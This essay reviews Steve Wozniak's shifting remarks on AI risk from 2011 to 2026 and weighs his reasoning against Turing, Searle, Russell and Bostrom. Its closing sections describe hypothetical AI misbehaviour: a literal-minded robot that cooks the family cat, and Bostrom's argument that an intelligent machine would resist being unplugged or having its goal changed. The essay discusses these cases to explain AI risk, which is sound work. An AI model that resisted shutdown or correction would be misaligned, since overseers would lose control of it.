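# Steve Wozniak's change of mind on AI, 2016 to 2018: why he stopped fearing it and doubted that it understands

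## What Wozniak said about AI up to early 2016

Steve Wozniak, an American hardware engineer rather than an AI researcher, co-founded Apple with Steve Jobs and designed its first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II. According to the usual account, retold in IEEE Spectrum, he first showed Jobs a working Apple I prototype on 29 June 1975, when a character typed on a keyboard appeared on a screen. Wozniak played down his work on the Apple II, telling an audience in Buffalo in April 2015 that it "may have taken two weeks total", as Robinson reported in *Technology, innovation, creativity define future, Wozniak tells UB audience* (2015). He left Apple in 1985 to finish a degree in electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. He then taught computing to schoolchildren for ten years, according to David Glance, who interviewed him for The Conversation.

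Wozniak's opinions on AI are known mostly from press reports of his talks and interviews, often in paraphrase. They drew notice in March 2015, when he said that computers would take over from humans, and again from October 2016, when he began telling audiences that he had reversed his view. But he had already changed his mind at least once before 2015, and in June 2015 he said that he had got over his fear.

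### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

Better-known people had opened the debate before Wozniak. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, while "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all" (reprinted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015*, 2015). They thought people were too complacent, and wrote that if a superior alien civilisation told us it would arrive in a few decades, we would hardly reply that we would leave the lights on. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for concern at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Entis's *The Future of AI Is 'Scary and Very Bad for People'* collects several other warnings. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, called AI the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, agreed with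 him and said he did not understand "why some people are not concerned". Hawking added that slow biological evolution would leave humans unable to compete.

These warnings are mainly about superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a less capable machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. The press often calls this "strong AI", though the philosopher John Searle used that phrase for a different thesis, that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. Consciousness means having experiences and feelings, and at least in principle a machine might perform well without it. The singularity is the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil's name for a time when machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and change becomes very fast. An AI agent, a term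 more common in later years, is an AI system that takes a goal and carries out many steps towards it by itself. Wozniak seldom kept these ideas apart in his talks, where he mixed up "conscious", "thinking" and "smarter than us", and this probably explains some of his apparent contradictions.

### From 2011 to 2014

Wozniak was talking about a machine takeover well before Hawking and Musk were in the news for it. "I think we lost the battle to the machines long ago," he said in June 2011, according to Geeky Gadgets (2011). He called the remark "partly a joke", but his serious point was that people already depended on too much machinery to get rid of it, and that once machines did their high-level thinking for them, nobody could ever turn the machines off. At a business summit on Australia's Gold Coast, he said he expected machines to match the human brain and people to retire into a pampered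 life, rather like pets, according to an undated report, International Business Times' *Steve Wozniak*. He kept using the pet comparison for years.

At a web conference at the Wharton business school in July 2012, Wozniak joked that robots would not be capable of world domination for at least another 40 years, "probably more", as Susan McDonnell reported in the school's magazine. In September he gave business leaders in Brisbane the same figure, with no sign of joking. He told them that 40 years would bring "computers that are conscious, that have feelings, that have a personality", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Wozniak hungry for AI era*. He said such a computer would read its owner's face and become a best friend. He also said that the field had made only "very tiny strides so far", so he was making a long-term forecast rather than describing the software of the day.

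The Next Web's *Wozniak on emerging technologies* (2013) quotes him describing a change of mind at the Georgia Institute of Technology around the start of February 2013. Asked what was coming next, he named computers that understand natural language, then self-driving cars, then "computers approaching consciousness, becoming brains", which he placed "a lot further off" than the other two. "I used to think that will never happen," he said, because the brain works quite differently from any computer and nobody knows how it works. He had thought that a computer could do a job, but a brain had to figure out how to do it. Now he believed that computers would figure it out too, and that this was "not too far off". The two phrases about timing are in tension. He may have meant that figuring things out would come sooner than consciousness, but the quotation is too short to settle it.

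A year later, Wozniak again doubted that computers could be made conscious. "We don't understand the brain," he said at the Apps World conference in San Francisco on 5 February 2014, according to Paul Krill's InfoWorld report, which MacDailyNews quotes at length. "How do we make a conscious computer?" He had told the Georgia Tech audience that he no longer accepted this argument. In an interview with InfoWorld, he described companion computers that would help people through the day and be more aware of context and more human in manner than existing ones, though perhaps not conscious. His doubt is therefore consistent with expecting very capable machines, but not with the conscious, feeling computers he had promised in Brisbane.

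### The Australian Financial Review interview

An interview in the Australian Financial Review in March 2015 made Wozniak known as a pessimist about AI. He told the paper, "Computers are going to take over from humans, no question," and agreed with Hawking and Musk that "the future is scary and very bad for people". Fox Business' *3 Things Apple Inc's Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Wants You To Know* quotes both remarks in the same words as Entis.

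Wozniak reasoned that people would build devices to take care of everything for them, and that the devices would come to think faster than people and then "get rid of the slow humans to run companies more efficiently". This is closer to managers losing their jobs to faster rivals than to a war with robots. The machines would not need to be conscious, only fast and motivated to be efficient, and he did not say where that motive would come from. He asked whether people would then be gods, family pets or "ants that get stepped on", and answered that he did not know. The idea of ending up as a pet had persuaded him to treat his own dog "really nice".

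In March 2015 Wozniak seems to have accepted that AI could outstrip human intellect within decades, but it is less certain that he made a 30-year forecast of his own. Trusted Reviews' *Apple's Steve Wozniak* says he suggested it could happen in 30 years, but doesn't quote him saying so. Entis mentions only "the next few decades", and presents that as Kurzweil's belief, which recent progress had led Wozniak to take seriously. The 30-year figure may well be Kurzweil's too, since he had for years put the singularity at 2045, exactly 30 years away at the time.

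According to Trusted Reviews, he said that only the end of Moore's law could save people from a takeover. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He thought quantum computing might keep the growth going, but said its researchers "really have nothing to show that's really usable". He still hoped quantum computers would come, and wanted people to pursue them for scientific exploration. This hope is odd, since he had just called the result very bad for people. His hope also counts against the paraphrase in ITPro's *Wozniak*, where he argues that automation will destroy creativity and that researchers should not strive for it. ITPro doesn't support this with a quotation, and the argument doesn't appear in the other reports.

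Accounts of the interview said that Wozniak had changed his mind. The physicist Max Tegmark is a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-based organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Tegmark (2015), in *Wozniak concerned about AI*, noted that Wozniak had "long dismissed the idea" of machines outstripping people within decades and had begun to consider it because of recent progress. VentureBeat gives the same account. It matches the doubts Wozniak expressed in February 2014, but is hard to reconcile with 2012 and 2013, when he was telling audiences that conscious computers were 40 years away or less. Perhaps he was thinking specifically of the singularity, in which machines build better machines, and had never counted a conscious companion as an example of it. Or he may have remembered his past opinions as more settled than they were.

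### From Sydney to Austin

By early May 2015, Wozniak had returned to his old joke. When someone raised the concern about giving AI too much intelligence, he replied that it had already happened: "The machines won 200 years ago. We made them too important." He added that this "makes us the family pet". MacDailyNews (2015) relays the exchange from another reporter.

Wozniak made a more careful statement at the World Business Forum in Sydney, where he tried to explain what machines lacked. CIO's *Self-programming machines next phase of computer science* is undated, but it groups him with Hawking, Musk and Gates, as the press was doing in 2015. Wozniak said that computers had always been given their instructions in advance, whereas people program themselves by learning, as a baby does when it works out how to hold a spoon. Speed didn't make up for this, he argued, because a machine can do a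 quadrillion things a second without working out for itself how to tackle a problem. "The human brain has an intuition," he said, roughly meaning that people can see for themselves what to do next and which approach might work.

He presented this barrier as temporary. Computers "will get to that stage", he said, and once they could program themselves, they would improve themselves faster than people could improve them. He called that the turning point. This is the mechanism of the singularity, and on this account the lack of intuition is the last thing keeping machines from surpassing people. He said, "I am hoping the computers only reach our level."

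In June he was much more optimistic when he spoke at the Freescale Technology Forum, a chip maker's conference in Austin, Texas. "I got over my fear that we'd be replaced by computers," he said, according to Snyder's *Apple’s co-founder* (2015). He still expected machines to become smarter than people and take charge, but he said it would be "hundreds of years down the stream" before they had the ability, and that it would turn out well. Silicon UK's *Apple Co-Founder Wozniak Predicts AI Will ‘Treat Humans As Pets’* (2015) quotes him more fully, though at second hand. There he gives two reasons for expecting machines to be kind. He thought smarter machines would "realize they need us", and that they would know they have to preserve nature, which includes humans. He also remarked that people were "at least the gods originally", apparently expecting the machines to feel some gratitude to their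 makers.

Tech Monitor called this "something of a U-turn", which is fair for the tone and the timescale. Three months earlier he had accepted a timescale of decades, and now he said centuries. Neither account of the Austin talk reports any new evidence that changed his mind. He still expected machines to overtake people and people to become pets, but he now liked the prospect. He thought people "want to be the family pet" and to have someone look after them. He said the idea had come to him a few years before, and that he had been feeding his dog fillet steak and chicken ever since. He still had more immediate worries, and Snyder reports that he cautioned at the same event that connected devices in the home could attack people.

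### The letters he signed

In its report on the Austin talk, Silicon UK wrote that Wozniak had "famously co-signed an open letter" against uncontrolled AI development. That description is loose. He signed two letters from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and only the first existed when the article came out.

That first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), dates from January, and the institute's page lists Wozniak among the prominent signatories. The letter is mild. It describes huge potential benefits, perhaps even an end to disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI safe and useful: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It proposes no limit on development. Many of the people building AI signed it, including DeepMind's three founders, so a signature is poor evidence that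 the signer was afraid.

Wozniak seems to have signed the open letter early. The journal AI Magazine printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its winter issue, with the earliest names listed "in order and as they signed". Wozniak comes directly after Musk and ahead of Bostrom and Hawking. Those three also appear in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice of 11 January from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks. If the printed order is literal, Wozniak had signed by then, two months before the newspaper interview. However, the list groups colleagues from the same institutions together, so someone may have rearranged it.

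The second letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), came out at an AI conference on 28 July, about a month after Austin. It concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people who meet set criteria. It argues that such weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power starts an arms race they will become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators. It calls for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The copy that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) circulated lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers, and names Wozniak among the notable signatories, as Fortune (2015) did when the news broke. The letter warns about how people would use machines that it expected to be feasible "within years, not decades", so someone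 who thought superintelligence was centuries away and would be benevolent could sign it without contradicting himself.

### Early 2016

At the Future Transport Summit in Sydney in 2016, Wozniak called the phrase "artificial intelligence" "horrible" because machines were starting to act more like people, according to CIO's *The Woz* (2016). He also opened the first session of the Advance Queensland Innovation and Investment Summit in Brisbane by video link from the United States, as SBS's *Major innovation summit kicks off in Qld* had announced. That summit apparently took place in April 2016 and was over by 11 May, when VoicePlus (2016) published the fullest account of it on its company blog.

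In that account Wozniak said the world was on the edge of an AI revolution that would matter as much as the digital one before it. He said he had spent his life thinking that people would never understand how the brain is wired or what consciousness and intuition are. "And now we're seeing so many signs that are getting so close," he said, giving the example of people speaking to their phones and getting answers. He was again withdrawing his doubt of February 2014, and on thin evidence, since a phone that answers questions shows little about how a brain works. As at the World Business Forum, he expected machines to develop ways of thinking by themselves in time. At the forum he had pointed out that speed alone does not give a machine a method for solving a problem. In the Queensland talk he pointed to an earlier step, saying that machines did not yet identify which problems need solving.

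## What he said from October 2016 to 2018, and how it compares with 2015

In the spring of 2016 Wozniak still expected machines to catch up with people eventually, but he kept finding more things they lacked. Sophos News (2016) reported in April that he thought machines would simply help people go further for the foreseeable future. He said they would need life experience as well as intelligence to match people, because a machine "hasn't lived". Around the same time, he said in his Queensland talk that the signs were "getting so close". The reversal he announced in October was therefore less sudden than it looked in the headlines.

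### The interview of October 2016

He first explained the new view at length in Business Insider's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak dismisses AI concerns* (2016), published on 9 October. He probably gave the interview at the Festival of Marketing, since the article's photograph came from there. He said he was no longer concerned about AI because Moore's law "isn't going to make those machines smart enough" to think as a person does. He argued that even machines that could out-think people would lack their intuition, since they could not work out what to do next or "what is an approach that might get me there". He also said people talked about independent thought in machines as if "it magically might arise on its own".

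The remark about Moore's law contradicts what he said in March 2015, when he thought only the end of Moore's law could save people from a takeover. He had assumed then that enough transistors would eventually produce a superior mind, and he no longer did. He had already said much the same about intuition at the World Business Forum in Sydney, but there he expected computers to acquire intuition in time. In the October quotations he dropped that expectation, which accounts for much of the reversal.

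He also said that even if machines did become independent thinkers, they would be "partners of humans over all other species just forever". He had been similarly optimistic in his Austin talk, but there he had described people as the machines' pets.

Business Insider contrasted him with Bostrom, who spoke at a technology conference in London on the same day. Bostrom expected human-level AI within decades and superintelligence soon afterwards, and thought that people could end up as its slaves. He said developers could avoid this by building AI that "wants the same things as we do". That outcome is close to Wozniak's partnership, but Wozniak seems to have expected it without the work Bostrom thought it would take. The two men were not answering each other. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says he's not concerned about AI anymore*, an earlier version of the Business Insider article, has the same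 quotations under a milder headline, and Wozniak mentions neither Bostrom nor Hawking in them.

### Interviews and talks in 2017

In April 2017, while putting on the second Silicon Valley Comic Con, Wozniak talked about AI to POPSUGAR, a lifestyle site. A blog reposted the interview on 22 April as *Steve Wozniak Isn’t Afraid of AI* (2017). By this account he had been afraid of AI at first, but calmed down after thinking about it more clearly and talking to his son, who works in robotics. He now thought the frightening future was "decades off". He said he might wonder unprompted about the best route home, whereas a computer would work on it only when asked. He also complained that people kept changing the test for AI, from tic-tac-toe to checkers to chess ("We keep raising the limit"), although he was himself proposing another test that machines would fail.

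He was less certain in this interview than its title suggests. He said that machines might have feelings that people would not recognise, and might not need the same things as people. He also said "I don't know better than other people" and that he understood "how realistic the fear is" for Musk and Hawking. He was more bothered that a worker with some skill might find that the job no longer existed.

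WIRED's *How Steve Wozniak Got Over His Fear of Robots*, published the same month, described the fear in its headline as one of robots "Turning People Into Pets". Wozniak had already told the Austin audience in June 2015 that people wanted to be pets, so if he ever had that fear, he had lost it two years before the article.

On 25 May he was interviewed at the C2 conference in Montreal before about 1,200 people. His interviewer later wrote in *Why Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Is the Original Geek* (Reingold, 2017) that Wozniak thought AI was nothing to fear because people were still very far from replicating "the human elements of a good decision".

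At the Digital Summit in Seattle that year, he said it would probably be "a couple hundred years" before machines could do everything and run the world, according to GeekWire. "I don't worry about machines being the masters of us," he said. But he did worry about job losses, which he thought had already begun. He pointed out that people had made clothes by hand 200 years earlier and had to find other work when machines took over. "Economics tends to always win," he said, calling that "a real fear".

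In Moscow he was more emphatic. He spoke at Moscow State University on 7 October, according to RT's *‘I’m not afraid of robots and you shouldn’t be’* (2017), at an event Sputnik (2017) identifies as the NAUKA 0+ science festival. He said he understood Hawking's and Musk's view, "but I changed my mind". He had thought through what it would take to build machines truly dangerous to humankind and found "too many steps in the way". In particular, he said, "we don't know how the human brain really works".

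Later that month he spoke at Money 20/20, a financial technology fair in Las Vegas, in a session organized by Feedzai, which sells AI for fraud prevention. Two reporters covered it separately. In Fox Business' *Steve Wozniak Does Not Share Elon Musk's Dire View of AI*, he says that "we get to run the machines", and that nobody had ever talked about a machine that would sit and think, "What problem should be solved?" In Cocheo's *“The Woz” on our technological lives*, he makes a similar point about Watson, IBM's question-answering system, which "has to be tightly trained". He called stories of robots running the world "a worthless concept, though it's fun to write about".

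In Las Vegas, Wozniak talked about employment again, and this time he called the idea that technology would replace jobs "a scare story". According to Cocheo, he thought AI would end up creating jobs. He sometimes wondered whether a company might make more money if AI ran it without a human chief executive. In March 2015 he had used almost the same idea, that machines would remove slow humans to run companies more efficiently, as his example of a frightening future.

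He also proposed "Woz's Law" to protect robots from people, the reverse of the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which protect people from robots. According to Fox Business, he suggested in both Moscow and Las Vegas that people treat a thinking robot like a beloved pet that could someday be their master. Cocheo thought a similar remark was partly a joke. Fox Business also reports that he thought that robots would become dangerous only if people made them so, and that humanity would hold back, as it had with nuclear weapons.

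### Stockholm, Orlando and San Francisco, 2018

The Nordic Business Forum had billed Wozniak's talk in Stockholm in January 2018 as a moderated discussion of innovation and technology. Meyer (2018), in *Steve Wozniak Doesn’t Know Whether to Believe in Elon Musk Anymore*, focuses on Wozniak's frustration with Tesla, which he thought promised more than its technology delivered. He had told the Las Vegas audience that Tesla was at "Level 2". This refers to the car industry's scale of driving automation, on which a Level 5 car never needs a driver, but Cocheo took it for a scale of AI in general.

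By October 2019 he had "really given up" on Level 5 autonomy and did not know whether he would live to see it, according to *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Pumps the Brakes on Autonomous Vehicles* (Morris, 2019). In 2013 he had expected self-driving cars well before anything like a conscious computer. Losing confidence in the cars may have made him more doubtful about conscious computers too. This is a guess, though the timing fits.

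In October 2018 he spoke in Orlando at .conf18, the data-analysis company Splunk's conference. Mike Moore of TechRadar quotes him asking what it would take for machines to take over. "Every machine would have to talk to every other machine," he said, and "It isn't going to happen." He joked that he had been at a company where the engineers worked out how to build a brain: "it takes nine months." He also said that an AI system might need thousands of pictures before it could identify a dog, and still could not tell whether the dog was really there or on a poster, which a one-year-old could do.

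He spoke more favorably of the technology at the Fog World Congress in San Francisco, an event about computing spread across many local devices. "Neural networks can do amazing things," he said, according to Computerworld (2018), and he called machine learning "beautiful". But Wozniak, then 68, did not expect machines to have "real thoughts and feelings" and care about things. "I don't think it's going to happen in my lifetime," he said. He repeated that nobody really knows how the brain works, this time to explain why he doubted that machines would read people's minds.

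### Two changes of mind

His answers to three basic questions changed as follows.

| Date | Will machines think? | When? | What becomes of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Yes, and faster than people | Apparently within decades | Gods, pets or ants; the future is "very bad for people" |
| June 2015 | Yes, and they will be smarter than people | "Hundreds of years" | Well-kept pets |
| October 2016 | Not as people do; they lack intuition | No date | Partners, if machines ever do think independently |
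| 2017 | Perhaps, but they do not choose their own problems | "Decades off" (April); "a couple hundred years" (Seattle) | They stay in charge; he gives conflicting answers on jobs |
| October 2018 | Not with "real thoughts and feelings" | Not in his lifetime | Machines help them to live better |

Wozniak's first change of mind was about whether to fear AI. It had begun by early May 2015, when he answered the concern with a joke about pets, as MacDailyNews relayed. By June he had said outright that he was over his fear, although he still expected machines to become superior.

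His second change of mind, in October 2016, was about whether machines would think as people do. He became less confident that this would ever happen, and he began to give reasons for doubt. The long timeline was not new, since he had already said "hundreds of years" in Austin. When he told audiences in 2017 that he had changed his mind, he did not distinguish this change from the first, and neither did most of the reporters.

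Most of his reasons were old. His main argument in Moscow, that nobody understands the brain, was the one he had used in San Francisco in February 2014, and he told the Las Vegas audience that he grew up thinking a computer "couldn't get anywhere near a human brain, and never would". He had given up this belief by early 2013, returned to it in 2014, dropped it again in 2015 and taken it up again by 2017. In the remarks that reporters quoted, he did not link any of these changes of mind to a discovery about the brain.

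In 2017 Wozniak made two very different forecasts, "decades off" and "a couple hundred years." They may refer to different things, since the first was about a frightening future in general and the second was about machines that could do everything and run the world. But in March 2015 he had been alarmed by a future that was also roughly decades away, so distance alone cannot explain why he felt calm in April 2017.

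The remarks about jobs are harder to reconcile. In Seattle he was worried ("a real fear"), and in Las Vegas he said there was nothing to worry about ("a scare story"), yet both times he cited the long history of machines replacing workers. He could have meant that some people lose their jobs while new ones appear elsewhere. That position is coherent, but he did not spell it out, and the two phrases do not both fit it.

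### How reliable the record is

Wozniak never wrote his argument out, so the evidence is short press interviews, reporters' notes of live talks and a few later recollections. His exact wording is often uncertain. For example, Fox Business reported from Las Vegas that under Woz's Law people shouldn't be allowed to harm "a thinking robot". Cocheo, reporting the same session, has him say that a human being "should never harm a robot", which would also cover robots that don't think.

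Paraphrases also make his view less clear. Moore writes that Wozniak doubted whether AI was ready to take over "just yet", but in the quotation that follows, Wozniak flatly denies that it will happen. Computerworld summarizes him as saying that AI will "never really" supplant people "in the near future", which could mean never or not soon. Fox Business's quotation from Moscow about "too many steps" comes from RT, which, like Sputnik, is a Russian state outlet.

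His own explanations of the change do not agree either. In 2016 he cited Moore's law and intuition, and in April 2017 he cited the talk with his son. At the Nordic Business Forum in Helsinki in 2019, he said he had once believed that computers would become conscious, "and even have feelings and care about you". According to the organiser's summary, he began to rethink when other industry leaders started calling AI the greatest threat to humanity. But in March 2015 he had responded to those warnings by agreeing with them. He could have meant the months that followed, or he may have been remembering something else. In Helsinki he described giving up the belief from his 2012 Brisbane talk, about a computer that becomes a best friend, rather than his fear of a takeover.

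Wozniak's broad position is much better supported than the details. Reporters for different publications in several cities heard him say that he was not afraid, that machines do not set their own problems and that nobody understands the brain. His exact timescales and his view on jobs each depend on one or two remarks that he contradicted elsewhere.

### Whether the view lasted

He was still calm in February 2023, when he said in a television interview that people "would still be in control" and that a machine would not ask itself what to do today, as quoted in MacDailyNews' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak on Artificial Intelligence*. The next month he, Musk and more than 1,000 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI, as Kahn (2023) reported. Although this looks like a return to his old fear, he told CNN that he wasn't worried about AI itself,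 only about its falling into the wrong hands, according to Fortune (2023). Taylor (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*, reports that he also warned the BBC about "bad actors" who would use AI to trick people about who they were. He wanted regulation but doubted that it would work, because "the forces that drive for money usually win out", much as he had said in Seattle. In October 2025 he signed another statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Both Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* and an AFP report on SpaceDaily list him among the signatories. Worry about fraudsters does not explain that signature, but he may have thought superintelligence unlikely and still worth forbidding.

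In the spring of 2026 he gave the same reasons as in 2017. He told CNN in March that he had seen no sign "that we understand well enough how the brain works" for AI to replace a human and care about things, according to Tom's Guide's *'I am not a fan of AI'* (2026). But TechSpot reports that he conceded AI might someday be even smarter and understand you as another person would. Rogelberg's *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI* (2026) reports that he hardly used AI and was "disappointed a lot" by what it wrote. He was blunter at a San Francisco event held by the electronics company Dreame, where he said "I don't believe we'll hit AGI," according to TechRadar's *The biggest surprise of my recent San Francisco trip*. He explained that when he went back to college he had worked with people who were trying to model the brain and struggled with even small parts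 of it. But that was in the 1980s, long before he predicted conscious computers, so it cannot by itself explain why he changed his mind. WGVU's *The Woz at GVSU* (2026) reports that in May he told graduates in Michigan they already had AI, "actual intelligence", and PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* (2026) reports that he repeated the nine-months joke. In a Zurich talk released as a podcast in June, he doubted that AI would replace workers, since people must check what it produces, and said that relatives of his had lost $400,000 to AI-enabled scams, according to a summary by CEOInterviews.AI.

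## Does it follow that AI is no threat?

By February 2018 Wozniak was saying that artificial intelligence "doesn't scare me at all", according to MacDailyNews (2018), which relays another reporter's article. He never set out the whole argument in one place, but his remarks fit together roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how the brain works, so nobody can build a machine that thinks as a person does.
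2. The machines that people can build only solve the problems people give them, and they do not really understand or feel anything.
3. A machine with no understanding, feelings or purposes of its own is no danger to people.
4. Even a dangerous machine would face too many practical steps before it could take over.
5. Even if machines did come to think independently, they would be people's partners.

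Conclusion: people have no reason to fear AI.

Wozniak stated all of these premises except the third. He came closest to it in his 2023 television interview. "We're going to program them specifically to solve individual problems," he said, "but not the whole life," and he took this to mean that people would stay in control (MacDailyNews, 2023). The argument depends heavily on the third premise, because the first two describe machines without mentioning danger. Either of the last two premises might still support the conclusion if the third is false.

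### Building a mind without understanding the brain

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier defended the first premise better than Wozniak did. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, he says that scientists do not know how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts. He calls it absurd to conclude that full understanding must be close because knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially. He argues that someone who doesn't know how far away a goal is cannot tell when he will reach it from how fast he is speeding up.

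Kurzweil had relied on that kind of growth in *The Singularity*, a talk from about 2001. He expected that within about twenty years a thousand dollars would buy enough hardware to match the 20 million billion calculations a second that he attributed to a brain. He admitted that the software was a separate and more controversial question, and that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

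This distinction also applies to Wozniak's remark about Moore's law. He was right that more transistors will not make a machine think, but Kurzweil had never said that they would. Half a century earlier, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, had likewise thought that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He thought that machines were probably fast enough already (Turing, 1950).

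Kurzweil expected to get the software by studying the brain, so he shared Wozniak's assumption that a builder has to understand the brain. But engineers can often build something that works without copying nature. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) makes this point in reply to Wozniak, who had told a Brazilian magazine that no robot would ever make a cup of coffee. He reasoned that a person spends 10 or 20 years learning everything the task involves, and that nobody could program all that. According to the reply, a machine doesn't have to learn the way people do. Garry Kasparov spent his life learning chess, but the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, did its learning for it.

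Wozniak could object that this reply works only if the programmers fully understand the problem, and nobody fully understands intuition. Turing's proposal doesn't require that understanding. He suggested writing a simple "child" program and then educating it with reward signals, which would make the preceding behaviour more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which would make it less likely. The experimenter would try one child machine after another and keep what worked, which Turing compared to evolution. Evolution produced brains without anyone understanding how they work, and Turing expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

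People could build a mind without understanding the brain, but their ignorance makes it hard to predict when. John McCarthy, one of the first AI researchers, guessed in 1977 that human-level AI would take between five and 500 years. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, thought this was still true. If nobody knows what is missing, Wozniak had little basis for his "couple hundred years", and people who expect human-level AI very soon also need other evidence.

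### Orders, understanding and feelings

Wozniak told Bloomberg that AI "has never sat down and asked" what it should do next, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak Talks Zuckerberg, Bitcoin and AI*. Ada Lovelace made a similar objection in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

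Turing replied that Lovelace had no evidence of machines that could originate anything, but that this did not show such machines to be impossible. Another version of the objection is that a machine can never surprise anyone. Turing said that machines often surprised him, because knowing the rules does not mean knowing everything that follows from them. He included "have initiative" in a list of things that people said no machine would ever do. He thought people made such claims because they had seen thousands of machines, each with one narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. This explanation may fit Wozniak particularly well, since he had designed machines for a living.

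Still, Turing showed only that a machine can behave in ways its makers did not foresee, not that it would choose its own goals. In his scheme, the teacher decides what to reward. This reply therefore does little to weaken Wozniak's point about choosing problems.

Wozniak also doubted that machines would have "real thoughts and feelings". Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, made a similar argument in 1949, when he said he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice, he wrote, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

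Turing then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine explains that the phrase means a typical one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep answering like this, Jefferson would no longer call it an easy trick. He agreed that consciousness was mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before judging how well a machine performed.

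Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, denied that good answers are evidence of understanding, which strongly supports Wozniak's doubt that AI understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could work out that he hadn't eaten it, although the story didn't say so, and some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

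Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first by shape. They then give him a third batch, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the second batch is a story, the third is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer following the same rules has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

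The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders say that a subsystem in his head would understand it even if he did not. Searle replied that this subsystem would know only which squiggle follows which. But the defenders deny that, so his answer will not persuade anyone who already disagreed with him.

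Even if Searle were completely right, Wozniak could not conclude that AI is no threat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that programming can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding. Searle assumed that the room's answers were perfect. If the slips of paper coming out of the room were payment orders, a bank would carry them out whether or not anyone inside understood them. Searle also regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and allowed that another machine with the same causal powers could think too.

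### Danger without feelings

Wozniak's argument fails at its unstated third step. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people define an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. Catastrophe then requires only a very capable machine and people who cannot specify completely and correctly what they want. Russell thinks the danger doesn't depend on an "emergent consciousness that spontaneously generates its own objectives", an idea that both men find far-fetched and that Wozniak had mocked in 2016.

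Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, described the problem mathematically. Suppose a situation has *n* variables and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them. The machine will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if that improves its score at all. If people care about one of those variables, they may get a terrible result from a machine that has done exactly what they asked.

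In an example from the Future of Life Institute, a family asks its robot to cook a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat, so the robot cooks the cat. The objective included taste and protein but not the cat's life. The robot was the kind of obedient machine that Wozniak found reassuring. It was solving a problem the family had chosen, had no malice, and did not know what the cat meant to them.

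He could fairly reply that people would fix such a robot after the first accident, or before it. A large-scale danger requires a machine that can resist correction. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explains why a highly intelligent machine might have a reason to resist. A machine is more likely to achieve almost any long-term goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones.

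Wozniak thought about this problem in terms of feelings. In Moscow he said that if machines ever acquired feelings, they should not have to worry that "humans will unplug me or erase my memories", according to Sputnik International's *Apple Co-Founder Steve Wozniak* (2017). His solution was for people to be the machines' best friend. But on Bostrom's account a machine could have a reason to avoid being unplugged without feeling fear, because the robot cannot cook dinner once it is unplugged, however kindly people treated it before.

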